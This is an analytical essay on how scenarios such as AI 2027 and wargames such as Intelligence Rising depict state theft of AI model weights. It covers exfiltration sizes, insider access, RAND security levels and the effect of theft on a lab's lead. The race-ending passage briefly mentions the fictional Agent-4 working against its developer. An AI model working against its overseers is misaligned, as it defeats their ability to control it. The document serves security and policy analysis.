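# Theft of Model Weights in Published AI Scenarios and Wargames

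## The exercises, and what it means to steal a model

The theft of a leading AI model by a rival state recurs in the scenarios and wargames that researchers use to think about advanced AI. Typically, the United States and China, with their AI companies, compete to build systems that can do much of AI research and eventually outperform people at nearly everything. The side that is behind steals a copy of the leader's model. The consequences depend on how useful the copy is to the thief and whether the victim discovers the theft.

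*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed story of this kind. In it, China steals Agent-2, the best model of the fictional US company OpenBrain, for OpenBrain's Chinese rival, DeepCent. Steven Veld's variant of that story, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (AI Futures Project, 2026), includes a second theft that nobody in the United States notices. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 sessions of the game Intelligence Rising and lists the theft of models or research secrets among the most common events.

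### What a copy of the weights is worth

A large language model is a neural network that turns text into numbers, combines them with billions of other numbers, called weights, and turns the result back into text. Developers set the weights by training the network. It makes a prediction, a program compares the prediction with the right answer and adjusts the weights slightly, and the cycle repeats over an enormous body of text. The finished weights are stored as a file, which takes up terabytes for the largest models. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organisation RAND, focuses on protecting the weights because they are the product of everything expensive about making a model, including the data, the computing and the researchers' improvements to the method.

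A thief who has the weights can skip the training run. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The time saved may matter more than the money. In AI 2027, one of OpenBrain's large training runs would take about 150 days in its giant new data centres. A rival with fewer chips would need longer, if it knew how to do the training at all.

According to RAND, a thief who has stolen a model's weights still needs computing power for inference (running the finished model, as opposed to training it) and the model's architecture (the layout of the network before training), which the thief may be able to work out from the weights. Inference is cheap for one conversation. RAND estimated in 2024 that it cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. But the thieves in these stories want a research workforce, which takes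 far more computing power. OpenBrain at one point devotes 6% of its computing power to running 200,000 copies of a later model, Agent-3. A thief with half as many chips of the same quality, setting aside the same share, could run about 100,000 copies, each as capable as OpenBrain's.

OpenBrain updates Agent-2's weights every day, so a stolen copy starts to fall behind within a day unless the thief can train it further.

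A rival can get something like a model without taking the file, for instance by training its own model on the original's responses to customers. RAND counts this technique, known as distillation, among the ways of attacking a developer. In both AI 2027 and its variant, the thief copies the weights themselves.

### Algorithmic secrets

Developers also guard their algorithmic secrets, which are the research ideas, code and training methods that make one company's models better than another's for the same money. In *Security Forecast*, a supplement to AI 2027, Dean (2025) estimates that a thief must move about 2 TB a month to steal weights, but only about 1 KB a month to steal the secrets that matter. Dean calls this a gap of around a million times, but his figures make it about two billion.

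One kilobyte is roughly 170 words of plain text, which an employee can memorise or mention to a friend. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND follow-up to the work on weights, reports that participants in an expert workshop thought an idea as important as the attention mechanism behind today's language models could leak through an overheard phone call. Dean estimates that around 1,000 employees at a leading US company have fairly broad access to such ideas, and suggests that a $5,000 bribe to an office cleaner might be enough to get some of these ideas.

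Two terabytes is a lot of data to transfer by comparison, though perhaps less than it sounds. Spread evenly over thirty days, the transfer would use about six megabits a second, roughly the traffic of one high-definition video stream. So the size of the weights protects them only if the developer restricts or monitors what leaves the data centre. Dean names restricting those outgoing high-bandwidth connections as the main difficulty in defending weights against organised criminals.

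A thief who steals weights can run the model the same week. A stolen secret provides no model, but it can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method of training a model on people's ratings of its answers. Someone who had stolen the method before its inventors published it would have had no model to run, but would have had an advantage that grew with each new generation of models, provided they also had the chips, data and engineers to use it. The two kinds of theft overlap somewhat, since weights can reveal some of the methods used to produce them.

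AI 2027 depicts the theft of secrets as constant and low-level, and the theft of weights as a single, much more complex operation that China expects to manage perhaps once. A victim can discover the theft of weights because it happens at a particular time and involves a large transfer of data. The victim usually can't discover that someone has passed on secrets remembered from a conversation.

### The lead, true and perceived

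The thief hopes to reduce the front-runner's lead, measured in calendar months. If DeepCent's best model today matches the best model OpenBrain had six months ago, OpenBrain has a six-month lead. AI 2027 puts OpenBrain's lead over DeepCent at about that length in mid-2026.

Outsiders have trouble measuring the gap between rival AI developers. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, one month after OpenAI released o1, a model of similar ability. Kokotajlo and colleagues think the true gap was wider, because OpenAI presumably had something as good as R1 in-house for a few months before o1 came out. The front-runner knows its own unreleased models but has to guess at its rival's.

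That guess is the perceived lead, and a theft can make it differ from the true lead. Suppose a developer believes it is six months ahead, and a rival copies its newest model without anyone noticing. The rival has gained a great deal, but the developer and the government that relies on its estimate keep planning around a six-month lead.

### Security levels

RAND's security levels, SL1 to SL5, rank a developer by the strongest class of attacker it can probably withstand. The descriptions below condense the definitions that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduce from the 2024 report.

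| Level | Attackers the developer can probably stop | Attacker's budget for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack targets at random | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Major criminal groups, industrial spies and the developer's own disloyal staff | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies on standard operations | Up to $10 million |
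| SL5 | The most capable states on their top-priority operations | Up to $1 billion |

Moving from SL4 to SL5 means defending against much larger operations. A standard state operation takes about 100 people working for a year, and the top cyber powers can each carry out more than 100 of them annually. A top-priority operation is closer to 1,000 people working for several years, with expertise years ahead of anything public. RAND is also more cautious about SL5, describing it as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most such attacks. The budgets probably understate the danger from states, since a state that has already built its tools and network of access can reuse them at little extra cost.

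Dean splits the scale into one version for weights and one for secrets. To meet a given level for weights, a developer must have a 95% chance of keeping them from the matching attacker for two months. For secrets, it must have a 95% chance of losing no more than 1 KB of the most important 10 KB of ideas from the past month. On the weights scale, he placed companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic at level 2 in December 2024, with Google perhaps at level 3. These are one forecaster's estimates, partly informed by anonymous polls at AI security workshops. OpenBrain has reached SL3 by the time China prepares to steal from it, so by RAND's definitions the company is not equipped to stop that attacker.

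### Stories, games and vignettes

A written scenario is a story about the future in which the authors choose every outcome. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote AI 2027 one period at a time, asking what would happen next. They scrapped the draft and started over many times until they had a version they found plausible. The Chinese theft of model weights succeeds in the scenario because they judged that it would. A scenario's strength is that it can describe a mechanism in enough detail for readers to dispute each step. It cannot show how often events would go that way, because it is a single case that the authors picked.

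In a tabletop exercise, people play the governments and companies and decide, turn by turn, what their side does. Fixed rules, dice or the facilitator's judgement then determine whether each action works, a process wargamers call adjudication. Intelligence Rising leaves a good deal of this to the facilitator. If many teams try to hack their rivals, that is some evidence about what people in those positions are tempted to do, at least people who know something about AI, as most of the players did. Whether the hacking succeeds is mostly evidence about the game's design and the facilitator.

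A planning vignette is much shorter. It describes a situation in a paragraph or a page, followed by a question about how to respond. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe a similar format, which they call a "decision game". Participants read a prompt, answer questions about it and explain their reasons within an hour or two. There is often nothing to adjudicate because the story goes no further. A vignette about a stolen model nearly always has to begin by telling participants about the theft, or they would have nothing to respond to, so the format is poorly suited to studying a theft that nobody notices. Scenario authors can easily describe such a theft because they see both sides, and so can a facilitator who resolves a team's secret action in private.

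### What the victim may learn

Detection means the victim learns that somebody took the weights, and attribution means it learns who did. A government deciding how to respond would also want to know which model the thief has and how the thief is using it. "Victim" is a loose word here because the company and its government may not know the same things at the same time.

In AI 2027, detection and attribution happen almost together because the operation that OpenBrain notices is plainly the work of a state. In another case, a company could find that terabytes had left its network for a rented server but not know who was renting it. A record of the transfer might not identify the model either, particularly if the thief encrypted the file before sending it. If a developer updates its weights every day, it could even know that the thief took "Agent-2" without knowing how good the stolen version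 was.

Use is probably the hardest to establish. In Veld's variant, DeepCent fine-tunes the stolen Agent-2 (trains it a little further for its own purposes) and prepares to release it under a new name, Deep-1. After the second theft, American intelligence sees that DeepCent suddenly has a far more capable model but does not know that a theft is the reason.

RAND's evidence on real operations suggests that a victim could plausibly be unaware of a theft. Most advanced persistent threats (long-running intrusions by well-resourced attackers, often states) go on for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted also said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. But a victim may know about an attack that never becomes public, and an intruder who has gone unnoticed for years may still be caught when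 two terabytes of data start to move. Neither finding establishes how likely a developer is to miss the copying of its best model, so the designers of each exercise had to decide this for themselves.

| Exercise | Date | Makers | Form | Who steals what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 | April 2025 | Kokotajlo and colleagues, of the AI Futures Project | Written scenario with two endings | China steals the weights of OpenBrain's Agent-2 |
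| Intelligence Rising | Free-form game from 2018, tabletop version from 2019; Gruetzemacher and colleagues review games from September 2020 to July 2024 | Shahar Avin, James Fox, Ross Gruetzemacher and collaborators | Tabletop exercise with a facilitator | Varies by session: states, and less often companies, steal weights or secrets from rival developers |
| What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control? | 2026 | Veld, in the MATS research programme, with the AI Futures Project | Written scenario, a variant of AI 2027 | China steals Agent-2, which the United States notices, and later Agent-4, which it does not |

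## The theft of Agent-2 in AI 2027

By the middle of 2026 in the story, China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power, in a mix of smuggled chips, older chips and domestic chips about three years behind the best. The General Secretary, who had long distrusted software companies, commits the country fully to AI. Chinese companies begin pooling their research under DeepCent, and the state starts building a giant data centre, the Centralized Development Zone, at the Tianwan nuclear power plant. But OpenBrain is using Agent-1 to speed up its research, and China falls behind on algorithms because its models are weaker. Chinese intelligence agencies step up their plans to steal OpenBrain's weights.

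### One chance

The agencies already steal research secrets from OpenBrain routinely, but the weights are much harder to get. China's cyber force thinks it can take them with the help of spies in the company, "but perhaps only once", because it expects OpenBrain to detect the theft and tighten security, which might make a second theft impossible. Party leaders therefore have to choose between taking Agent-1 now and waiting for a better model, at the risk that they can no longer get in by then.

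Kokotajlo and colleagues raise this as a question in the leaders' minds and don't work through it, but the choice is easy to write down. Call the chance of a successful theft now p1 and the value of Agent-1 to China V1. Call the chance of a successful theft later p2 and the value of the later model V2. With a single attempt available, China should steal now if

p1 × V1 > p2 × V2

and otherwise wait. Put another way, waiting pays as long as the prize grows faster than the chance of getting it shrinks.

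AI 2027 provides some of the figures needed to estimate how much China would gain from stealing each model. Agent-1 makes OpenBrain's algorithmic progress 50% faster in early 2026, adding half a month of progress for each month of use. Agent-2 triples the pace, adding two months for each month of use. Suppose China would benefit as much as OpenBrain does, could use Agent-1 from July 2026 or Agent-2 from March 2027, and counts its gains up to the end of 2027. Agent-1 would then give China 9 extra months of progress (18 months of use at half a month each), and Agent-2 would give it 20 (10 months of use at two months each). The chances of success used below, 60% in 2026 and 40% in 2027, are invented for illustration.

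| China's plan | Expected gain by the end of 2027, in months of extra progress |
|---|---|
| Try for Agent-1 in mid-2026; OpenBrain notices | 0.6 × 9 = 5.4 |
| Wait and try for Agent-2 in February 2027 | 0.4 × 20 = 8 |
| Try for Agent-1 in mid-2026; OpenBrain doesn't notice; try for Agent-2 in February 2027 | 2.4 + 8 + 1.8 = 12.2 |

On these numbers, China should wait, as it does in the story, unless it thinks its chance of success will drop below 27%. The real gains would be smaller, since China has fewer chips than OpenBrain and already has some useful models of its own. Its leaders also can't know in 2026 how good Agent-2 will be. Waiting is risky in the story too. Russia tries to steal Agent-2 but fails because it waited too long and spent too little on getting spies into the right places.

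The table's last row assumes that OpenBrain doesn't notice the first attempt. China then gets 2.4 months of expected progress from Agent-1 by the end of February 2027, 8 from the attempt on Agent-2, and 1.8 from continuing with Agent-1 in case that attempt fails, which is far more than it gets by waiting. With the same invented numbers, China should hold back in 2026 only if it thinks the chance of OpenBrain noticing is above about 62%. The "only once" premise therefore depends on the first attempt being detected. A thief confident of going unnoticed doesn't have to choose when to steal, because it can take whatever model is available and come back for the next one.

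### February 2027

OpenBrain starts the final stages of training Agent-2 in January 2027 and decides to keep the model in-house. Only about 200 OpenBrain researchers and 50 government officials are supposed to know its full capabilities. Several of them are spies, often coerced by China, for instance through family members still living there.

In February OpenBrain presents Agent-2 to the National Security Council, the Department of Defense and the government's AI safety institute. The officials care most about hacking. Agent-2 is only a little worse than the best human hackers, and OpenBrain can run thousands of copies at once. Someone suggests nationalising the company, but the President's advisers from the technology industry talk him out of it. He instead adds security requirements to OpenBrain's defence contract, but China acts before these can make a difference.

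In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, explains that China decides to steal the weights at this point because OpenBrain's systems are getting close to automating coding completely. In terms of the model above, V2 has become large and the spies have made it visible, while the new security requirements mean p2 is about to fall.

The theft depends on an insider with administrator access, who could be willing, coerced or unwitting. The attackers use this access to copy the weights in pieces from several servers at once and send them to China. They favour speed over stealth, and the active part of the operation takes less than two hours, although Chinese intelligence has spent years infiltrating the company. OpenBrain notices the transfer but doesn't prevent the theft.

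AI 2027 gives the file's size as about 2.5 TB, which looks wrong because it also describes the file as 5 trillion parameters at half precision. Half precision uses two bytes per parameter, which would make the file 10 TB. A file four times as large could still be copied within the two hours, since each piece takes under five minutes to copy at the stated size.

### The American response

The White House tightens its control over OpenBrain and adds military and intelligence staff to its security team. Their first job is to prevent another theft. OpenBrain trains its models across several sites that have to exchange weights quickly, so the team can't use the simplest reliable fix, which would be to close every high-bandwidth connection out of the data centres. Instead, it shuts most of the outside connections and keeps the links between training sites, with closer monitoring and another layer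 of encryption.

The President also authorises cyberattacks on DeepCent in retaliation. By then China has moved 40% of its AI computing power into the Centralized Development Zone, where it has cut outside connections and divided the project internally so that a breach in one part doesn't expose the rest. The attacks do no serious immediate damage. Both countries then reposition military forces around Taiwan to show they are serious, while DeepCent hurries to get Agent-2 running efficiently.

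The US cyberattacks launched in retaliation in February 2027 fail, which fits the estimates in Dean's *Security Forecast* that attacks this early would do little. He measures an AI's hacking ability by the length of the tasks it can complete half the time, based on how long a top five-person team would take. In a January 2025 poll of ten participants at an AI security forecasting session, the combined estimate was that American AI would need to handle tasks about 23 times as long as Chinese AI could before sabotage would add a month to the US lead within three months. Dean has OpenBrain's AI handling 24-hour tasks in April 2027 and DeepCent's handling 10-hour ones, an American advantage of only 2.4 times. By December the advantage grows to 50 times, and he expects US attacks to slow DeepCent's research by 40%, compared with 3% in April.

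### From SL3 towards SL5

Dean expects OpenBrain to need about 12 months to raise the security of its weights from SL3 to SL5, even with the government making it a top priority. In the table below, a score of 3.3 means SL3 with some progress towards SL4.

| Date | OpenBrain, weights | OpenBrain, secrets | DeepCent, weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| December 2025 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
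| December 2026 | 3.3 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| April 2027 | 3.8 | 3.3 | 4.2 |
| August 2027 | 4.3 | 3.9 | 4.6 |
| December 2027 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

DeepCent starts with almost no security because Chinese developers are publishing their models anyway. By the end of 2026 it is more secure than OpenBrain, mostly because it fears American sabotage. Its work is also concentrated at one site, which is easier to guard than OpenBrain's scattered data centres.

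OpenBrain protects its secrets less well than its weights for most of the period. By May 2027 the US government thinks the weights are safe enough for now, but the company's researchers still work in an ordinary San Francisco office and share houses with employees of rival companies. One spy keeps passing research ideas to Beijing until August, when the government catches the spy by wiretapping OpenBrain's staff. Dean dates OpenBrain's SL5 for secrets to December 2027 in his table but to 2028 in his text.

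Some of these estimates draw on polls of security professionals. The larger poll took place at an AI security workshop in Berkeley in November 2024, where 27 of about 30 participants answered.

| Statement | Agree | Neutral | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state will most likely steal frontier model weights from a US company before 2030 | 78% | 15% | 7% |
| No AI company will achieve SL5 for its weights without legal pressure or strong incentives, and government help | 63% | 19% | 19% |
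| If AI security became the government's top defence priority, with over $100 billion, SL5 for a whole frontier project would take less than six months | 22% | 22% | 56% |

The January 2025 group also gave a 41.5% chance that a data centre on the scale of Stargate, OpenAI's giant US project, would meet SL5 before 2028. It gave a 46.9% chance that the US government would find out within a month about a theft by a state in 2027. Dean raised both figures, reasoning that governments would be more involved if AI advanced as fast as it does in the scenario.

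The polls are decent evidence that a state could steal a leading model, but much weaker evidence for the date, since "before 2030" leaves almost three years after the theft in the story. People who attend a workshop on AI security are also more likely than most security professionals to expect such a theft. The 46.9% figure weakens the "only once" premise, because Chinese leaders who shared that estimate could reasonably hope to steal Agent-1 unnoticed. The premise could still hold if OpenBrain noticed the theft before the government did, or if the government found out after the first month but before China was ready to try again.

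### Why China steals the weights only once

In the scenario, OpenBrain finishes two more major models, Agent-3 and Agent-4, by September 2027, and China steals neither. One reader called it naive to assume that a determined state with insiders in place could take the weights only once or twice. Someone who had commented on the scenario before its release largely agreed and expected China to steal full weights again, probably those of Agent-3 or Agent-4. One author replied that another theft was very plausible and that the choice of whether to include one had been a toss-up.

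The author gave two main reasons, from memory, for including only one theft. OpenBrain and the US government could easily make a second attempt much harder and slower. China was also only two or three months behind throughout 2027, so it had too little to gain from another theft to justify the extra effort.

The first reason is fairly strong. OpenBrain closes many of its high-bandwidth connections, so a theft like the last one would need more than three months to move Agent-3's 10 TB. Agent-3 appears in March 2027 and Agent-4 in September, so a copy that took three months to arrive would have lost much of its value. China could mount a much larger operation, with about $1 billion and 1,000 experts, but US intelligence is confident it would see the preparations.

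This defence depends on the file staying large. The pre-release commenter had become less optimistic about limits on outgoing data because developers were moving towards smaller models with more reinforcement learning (training by rewarding successful attempts at tasks), and because thieves might be able to compress a model more than he had thought. Dean's own figures partly support this concern. They show the leading model's file shrinking from 10 TB in April 2027 to 5 TB in December, which would cut a three-month transfer to about six weeks. If thieves could compress Agent-3 to a quarter of its size without ruining it, they would need a little over three weeks.

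The second reason is weaker, since two months is a long time by the summer of 2027. In August OpenBrain's AIs make its algorithmic research 25 times faster, so two months of work equal about four years of progress without AI. Chinese leaders in the story fear that small differences in AI ability will become critical gaps in military power, and some propose trying harder to steal the weights again, perhaps by physically getting into a data centre. They have a lot to gain from a second theft, but its difficulty, which was the first reason, stops them.

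So "toss-up" seems about right, perhaps with a second theft more likely if models do get smaller. The commenter still found a single theft plausible, and pointed out that there are only three main models to steal before OpenBrain's security becomes very good. An operation that takes months to prepare can't happen many times in that period. Lifland told AXRP that the authors tried to get the most important high-level points right and had to fill in many details they considered individually unlikely. The number of thefts looks like one of these details.

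The reader who called the premise naive also asked why a rival would need the weights when it could distil a model by training on its answers. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) describes a joint advisory in which CISA, the NSA and the FBI accuse six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of doing this to American models. The agencies say the companies have used millions of requests to extract billions of tokens since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. In a joint report that November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rested on such extraction. Both accounts come from the American side, and it is hard to separate the effect of distillation from Chinese researchers' own achievements.

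Distillation can't replace the theft in February 2027, because a rival needs to be able to query a model to distil it and OpenBrain hasn't released Agent-2. Keeping the best model private protects it from distillation and makes its weights more worth stealing. Distillation becomes more useful in July, when OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini to the public, but by then the company has the stronger Agent-3 in-house and is two months from Agent-4.

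### Security levels in 2026

In AI 2027, the leading developer reaches SL3 by mid-2026. The limited public evidence is broadly consistent with this. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 analysis, puts the security of frontier AI companies at roughly SL3 and says that this level would not stop states. It also describes a reported breach at Anthropic in April 2026, in which unauthorised users reached the Mythos Preview model through access meant for an outside contractor on the day of its limited release. Using a model this way is very different from copying its weights, but an SL3 company should be able to guard against contractors, so the incident suggests that the rating may be too high.

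Companies' descriptions of their own security are hard to place on RAND's scale. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* quotes Anthropic's claim to be "highly protected" against most attackers, which could fit SL3 but doesn't show how the company would fare against the most capable states. The article argues that SL3 is appropriate for current models because criminals who stole the weights might publish them. It says real assurance would require SL5, but that even a safety-focused company shouldn't adopt SL5 alone, partly because less careful competitors would be pressuring it to move quickly. OpenBrain's security team faces similar pressure in early 2026, when the company mostly blocks security measures that would slow research.

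Google DeepMind's safety framework recommends security at around SL4 only once AI can do AI research with almost no human involvement, and around SL3 for systems slightly short of that. Agent-2 still works under human researchers, who each manage a team of AIs, so a company following this framework could probably keep a similar model at SL3. China steals Agent-2 from a company with roughly that level of security.

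SL5 is further off. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published the first revision of a standard for it, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, only in May 2026. A company that started from that document when it appeared would have about 19 months to match OpenBrain's date of December 2027. One of the open forecasts for the coming year in State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) is that an AI-led cyberattack will steal a closed model's complete weights.

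AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, has checked some of its predictions, but not those about security levels. Its *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measures such as revenue, computing power and benchmark scores had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace in 2025. A mid-2026 update raised the overall figure to between 70% and 90%. If companies reached SL3 roughly on schedule while their models ran late, they have slightly more time than OpenBrain had to improve security before building something like Agent-2.

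The project's grading also put the gap between the top US companies at zero to two months, whereas other companies trail OpenBrain by three to nine months in the scenario. The smaller gap makes the "only once" premise harder to defend. A thief could choose the least protected of several nearly equal companies and, if that company noticed, might still be able to steal from the others unless they tightened their security too.

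## What the stolen model does to the lead

DeepCent wants Agent-2 mainly to speed up its own AI research. How much DeepCent narrows OpenBrain's lead depends on how much Agent-2 speeds up that research and how fast OpenBrain advances in the meantime.

### The progress multiplier

AI 2027 measures the speed-up with a progress multiplier. A company with a multiplier of 3 makes as much algorithmic progress in one month as it would have made in three months without AI. Algorithmic progress means getting more ability out of the same computing power, for example through better training methods. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) defines the multiplier by comparing two versions of the leading project, one that uses AI in its research as normal and one that can't use any AI from after 2024. Neither may add much computing power.

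The multiplier covers the whole research process, including the wait for experiments, so it is much smaller than the speed-up in a single task such as coding. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that an AI as good as the best human coders, working faster and in many copies, would make coding about 100 times faster. They estimate that algorithmic progress would be only about five times faster, because someone would still have to choose the experiments, wait for them and interpret the results.

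Growth in computing power is a separate source of progress, and Kokotajlo and colleagues think it accounts for about half of the total. A multiplier of 10 therefore makes AI progress as a whole only about five times faster.

The table below combines the multipliers in the scenario with those in Dean's security forecast, which also covers DeepCent. A dash means neither source gives a figure.

| Date | OpenBrain | DeepCent |
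|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 1.3 | 1.15 |
| Early 2026 | 1.5 (first version of Agent-1) | – |
| December 2026 | 2 (latest Agent-1) | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | 3 (Agent-2) | – |
| March 2027 | 4 (Agent-3) | – |
| April 2027 | 5 | 4 |
| June 2027 | 10 | – |
| August 2027 | 25 | 10 |
| September 2027 | 50 (Agent-4) | – |
| December 2027 | 1,000 (Agent-5) | 200 |

These numbers are mostly informed guesses. In December 2025 Kokotajlo and Lifland added a disclaimer that their forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which presents the AI Futures Project's newer model, forecasts the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the model behind AI 2027. A significant reason is its lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before coding is fully automated. OpenBrain reaches full automation only with Agent-3, so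 the lower estimate applies to Agent-2. A thief would probably gain less from a model like Agent-2 than a multiplier of 3 suggests.

### From six months behind to two

DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain in mid-2026, and Dean keeps the gap about the same until the theft. On the day of the theft DeepCent has the same model as OpenBrain, but it can't match OpenBrain's research yet because it has to get Agent-2 running on a mixture of chips that are worse on average and harder to connect, with training code that fails more often. Agent-2 is good at fixing these problems, and within a month or so the Chinese project uses its chips almost as efficiently as the American companies use theirs.

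By August 2027 DeepCent has trained Agent-2 further and is two months behind OpenBrain, and the gap is the same in October. In the race ending, where OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4 despite signs that the model is working against it, the gap grows to three months in November.

Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute DeepCent's slower pace mainly to its shortage of chips, which stealing a model doesn't fix. In August DeepCent has 10% of the world's AI computing power and OpenBrain has 20%, so DeepCent can run only half as many experiments. That is probably a bigger problem than running fewer copies of the model. In June OpenBrain spends 25% of its computing power on experiments and only 6% on running Agent-3. In September it has 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person, but they make algorithmic progress only 50 times faster because there isn't enough computing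 power to test their ideas.

By August, China has also lost its last spy in OpenBrain, and new American export restrictions are making chips harder to get. It will have to train its own models from then on.

It is less clear that DeepCent would fall from two months behind to three. The wider gap fits the story's argument about chips, but it doesn't fit Dean's numbers. A company that is two months behind stays two months behind if its multiplier equals the leader's multiplier of two months earlier. This is true of DeepCent in August, when its multiplier reaches the 10 that OpenBrain had in June. But Dean has DeepCent's multiplier rising to 200 by December. If it grows at a steady percentage rate, it is about 45 in October, well above OpenBrain's 25 in August, so DeepCent should be catching up slightly.

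The shortage of chips also depends on how the United States divides its own supply. In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) expects the leading American company's share of the world's AI computing power to grow from 5% at the end of 2024 to 20% at the end of 2027. He expects China's share to stay around 12%, while more and more of it goes to a single national project.

Estimates for 2025 are consistent with a large American advantage in AI computing power, but not yet with one company having twice as much as China. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, an article that argues for sanctions, cites an October 2025 Federal Reserve analysis that gave the United States about 74% of the world's high-end AI computing power and China 14%. The research organisation Epoch AI measures computing power by the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a leading AI chip.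 Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s in 2025, and its *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* puts the world's working total at about 16 million at the end of that year. By these estimates, OpenAI had around 11% of the total, less than China as a whole.

A Chinese project that pooled most of the country's chips could have matched OpenAI in 2025, at least in quantity. If computing power remains spread across several American companies, a Chinese thief would be at less of a disadvantage than DeepCent is in the story. A disadvantage as large as DeepCent's would also require export controls to hold. According to Just Security, a senior US official said in February 2026 that the government believed DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwell chips, Nvidia's fastest.

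### How much research fits into two months

Calendar months are a misleading measure of a lead when the leader is speeding up. To convert a lead into research, add up the leader's multipliers for each month of it:

progress gap = m1 + m2 + … + mL

Here L is the lead in calendar months, and each m is the leader's multiplier in one of those months. The result is in months of unassisted progress. The next table applies this to OpenBrain. July's multiplier is an estimate that assumes steady growth between June and August. October's multiplier of 70 comes from the scenario's other ending, in which Agent-4 can speed up research 70-fold.

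| Time | Lead, in calendar months | OpenBrain's multipliers during the lead | Progress gap, in months of unassisted progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the speed of early 2026 | 6 | 1.5 throughout | 9 |
| End of February 2027, with the lead as it was before the theft | 6 | About 2 for four months, then 3 for two | 14 |
| Start of August 2027 | 2 | 10, 16 | 26 |
| Start of October 2027 | 2 | 25, 50 | 75 |
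| Start of November 2027, race ending | 3 | 25, 50, 70 | 145 |

The August figure could reasonably be anywhere from 20, counting both months at June's pace, to 50, counting both at August's. Even at 20, DeepCent has more research to catch up on in August than it had before the theft. It has cut the lead from six months to two, but each of those two months contains far more progress than a month did before the theft.

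DeepCent's own multiplier is 10 in August, so if OpenBrain stopped completely, DeepCent could close the 26-month gap in about two and a half months, or sooner if it kept speeding up.

The ability gained from a month of unassisted progress also varies. Kokotajlo and colleagues give the example of a research problem on which people would run into hard limits after five to ten years. With a multiplier of 100, AIs would reach them after 18 to 37 days. While the leader is stuck there, a rival can come close to its ability, even if the progress gap looked huge a few weeks earlier. OpenBrain may be near such a point in September, when it expects to soon reach the limits of Agent-4's basic design. So November's 145-month gap could greatly overstate the difference between the two companies' models.

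### Weights, secrets and chips

The stolen weights give DeepCent a one-time gain, while stolen secrets keep helping it until August and new chips help it every month. We can use the published multipliers to estimate roughly how much the stolen weights would help without any later improvement.

From March to July 2027, OpenBrain's monthly multipliers are about 4, 5, 7, 10 and 16, which add up to 42 months of unassisted progress. Suppose DeepCent starts March 14 months of progress behind, as in the table above. This assumes that the stolen weights give it a better research assistant but don't teach it OpenBrain's methods. The table below tracks DeepCent in three cases. The first case assumes a multiplier of 2, roughly what OpenBrain managed six months earlier. The third fills in the months between Dean's figures for April and August.

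| DeepCent from March to July 2027 | Progress made, in unassisted months | Progress gap at the start of August | Lag, in calendar months |
|---|---|---|---|
| No theft, multiplier of about 2 | 10 | 46 | 6.3 |
| Stolen Agent-2 without improvements, multiplier of 3 | 15 | 41 | 4.8 |
| Stolen Agent-2 with improvements, multiplier rising from 3 to 8 | 26 | 30 | 2.6 |

The figures in the last column come from adding up OpenBrain's recent months, working backward from the latest, until the total equals the gap. In the third case, July and June account for 26 of the 30 months, and a little over half of May accounts for the rest.

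On these numbers, the theft closes most of the gap in AI 2027. Without it, DeepCent would still be about six months behind in August. But the weights as stolen cut the lag by only about a month and a half, and improving the model cuts it by another two months. Some of that improvement comes from DeepCent's own training, and some probably comes from secrets, since China learns the design of Agent-3 and the plans for Agent-4 before it loses its last spy. China is also adding chips throughout. The published figures don't separate these contributions, and the stolen weights contribute to all of them, because DeepCent is improving Agent-2 rather than a weaker model of its own.

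The lead would be shorter if DeepCent could work out from the stolen weights everything OpenBrain knew in February. DeepCent would then start March level with OpenBrain and be one month behind in August. The two-month lead in the story falls between that and the 2.6 months in the table.

A thief that can't improve a stolen model therefore gets much less out of it than one that can, and loses its gains quickly if the victim's progress is accelerating. At the end of July, OpenBrain is making more progress in one month than DeepCent could make in five with the original Agent-2.

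### Keeping up without the weights

Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average since 2023, according to Just Security. That is close to the scenario, where DeepCent is six months behind before the theft. In the scenario, China could stay about half a year behind without stolen weights, but it needs them to get much closer while OpenBrain is speeding up.

An average lag of seven months doesn't show how well Chinese companies would do without American models, because some of these companies have apparently been learning from American models through distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. According to Just Security, DeepSeek used Claude partly to grade answers while training its own model, Moonshot concentrated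 on reasoning and tool use, and MiniMax, which was responsible for over 13 million of the exchanges, concentrated on coding and tool use.

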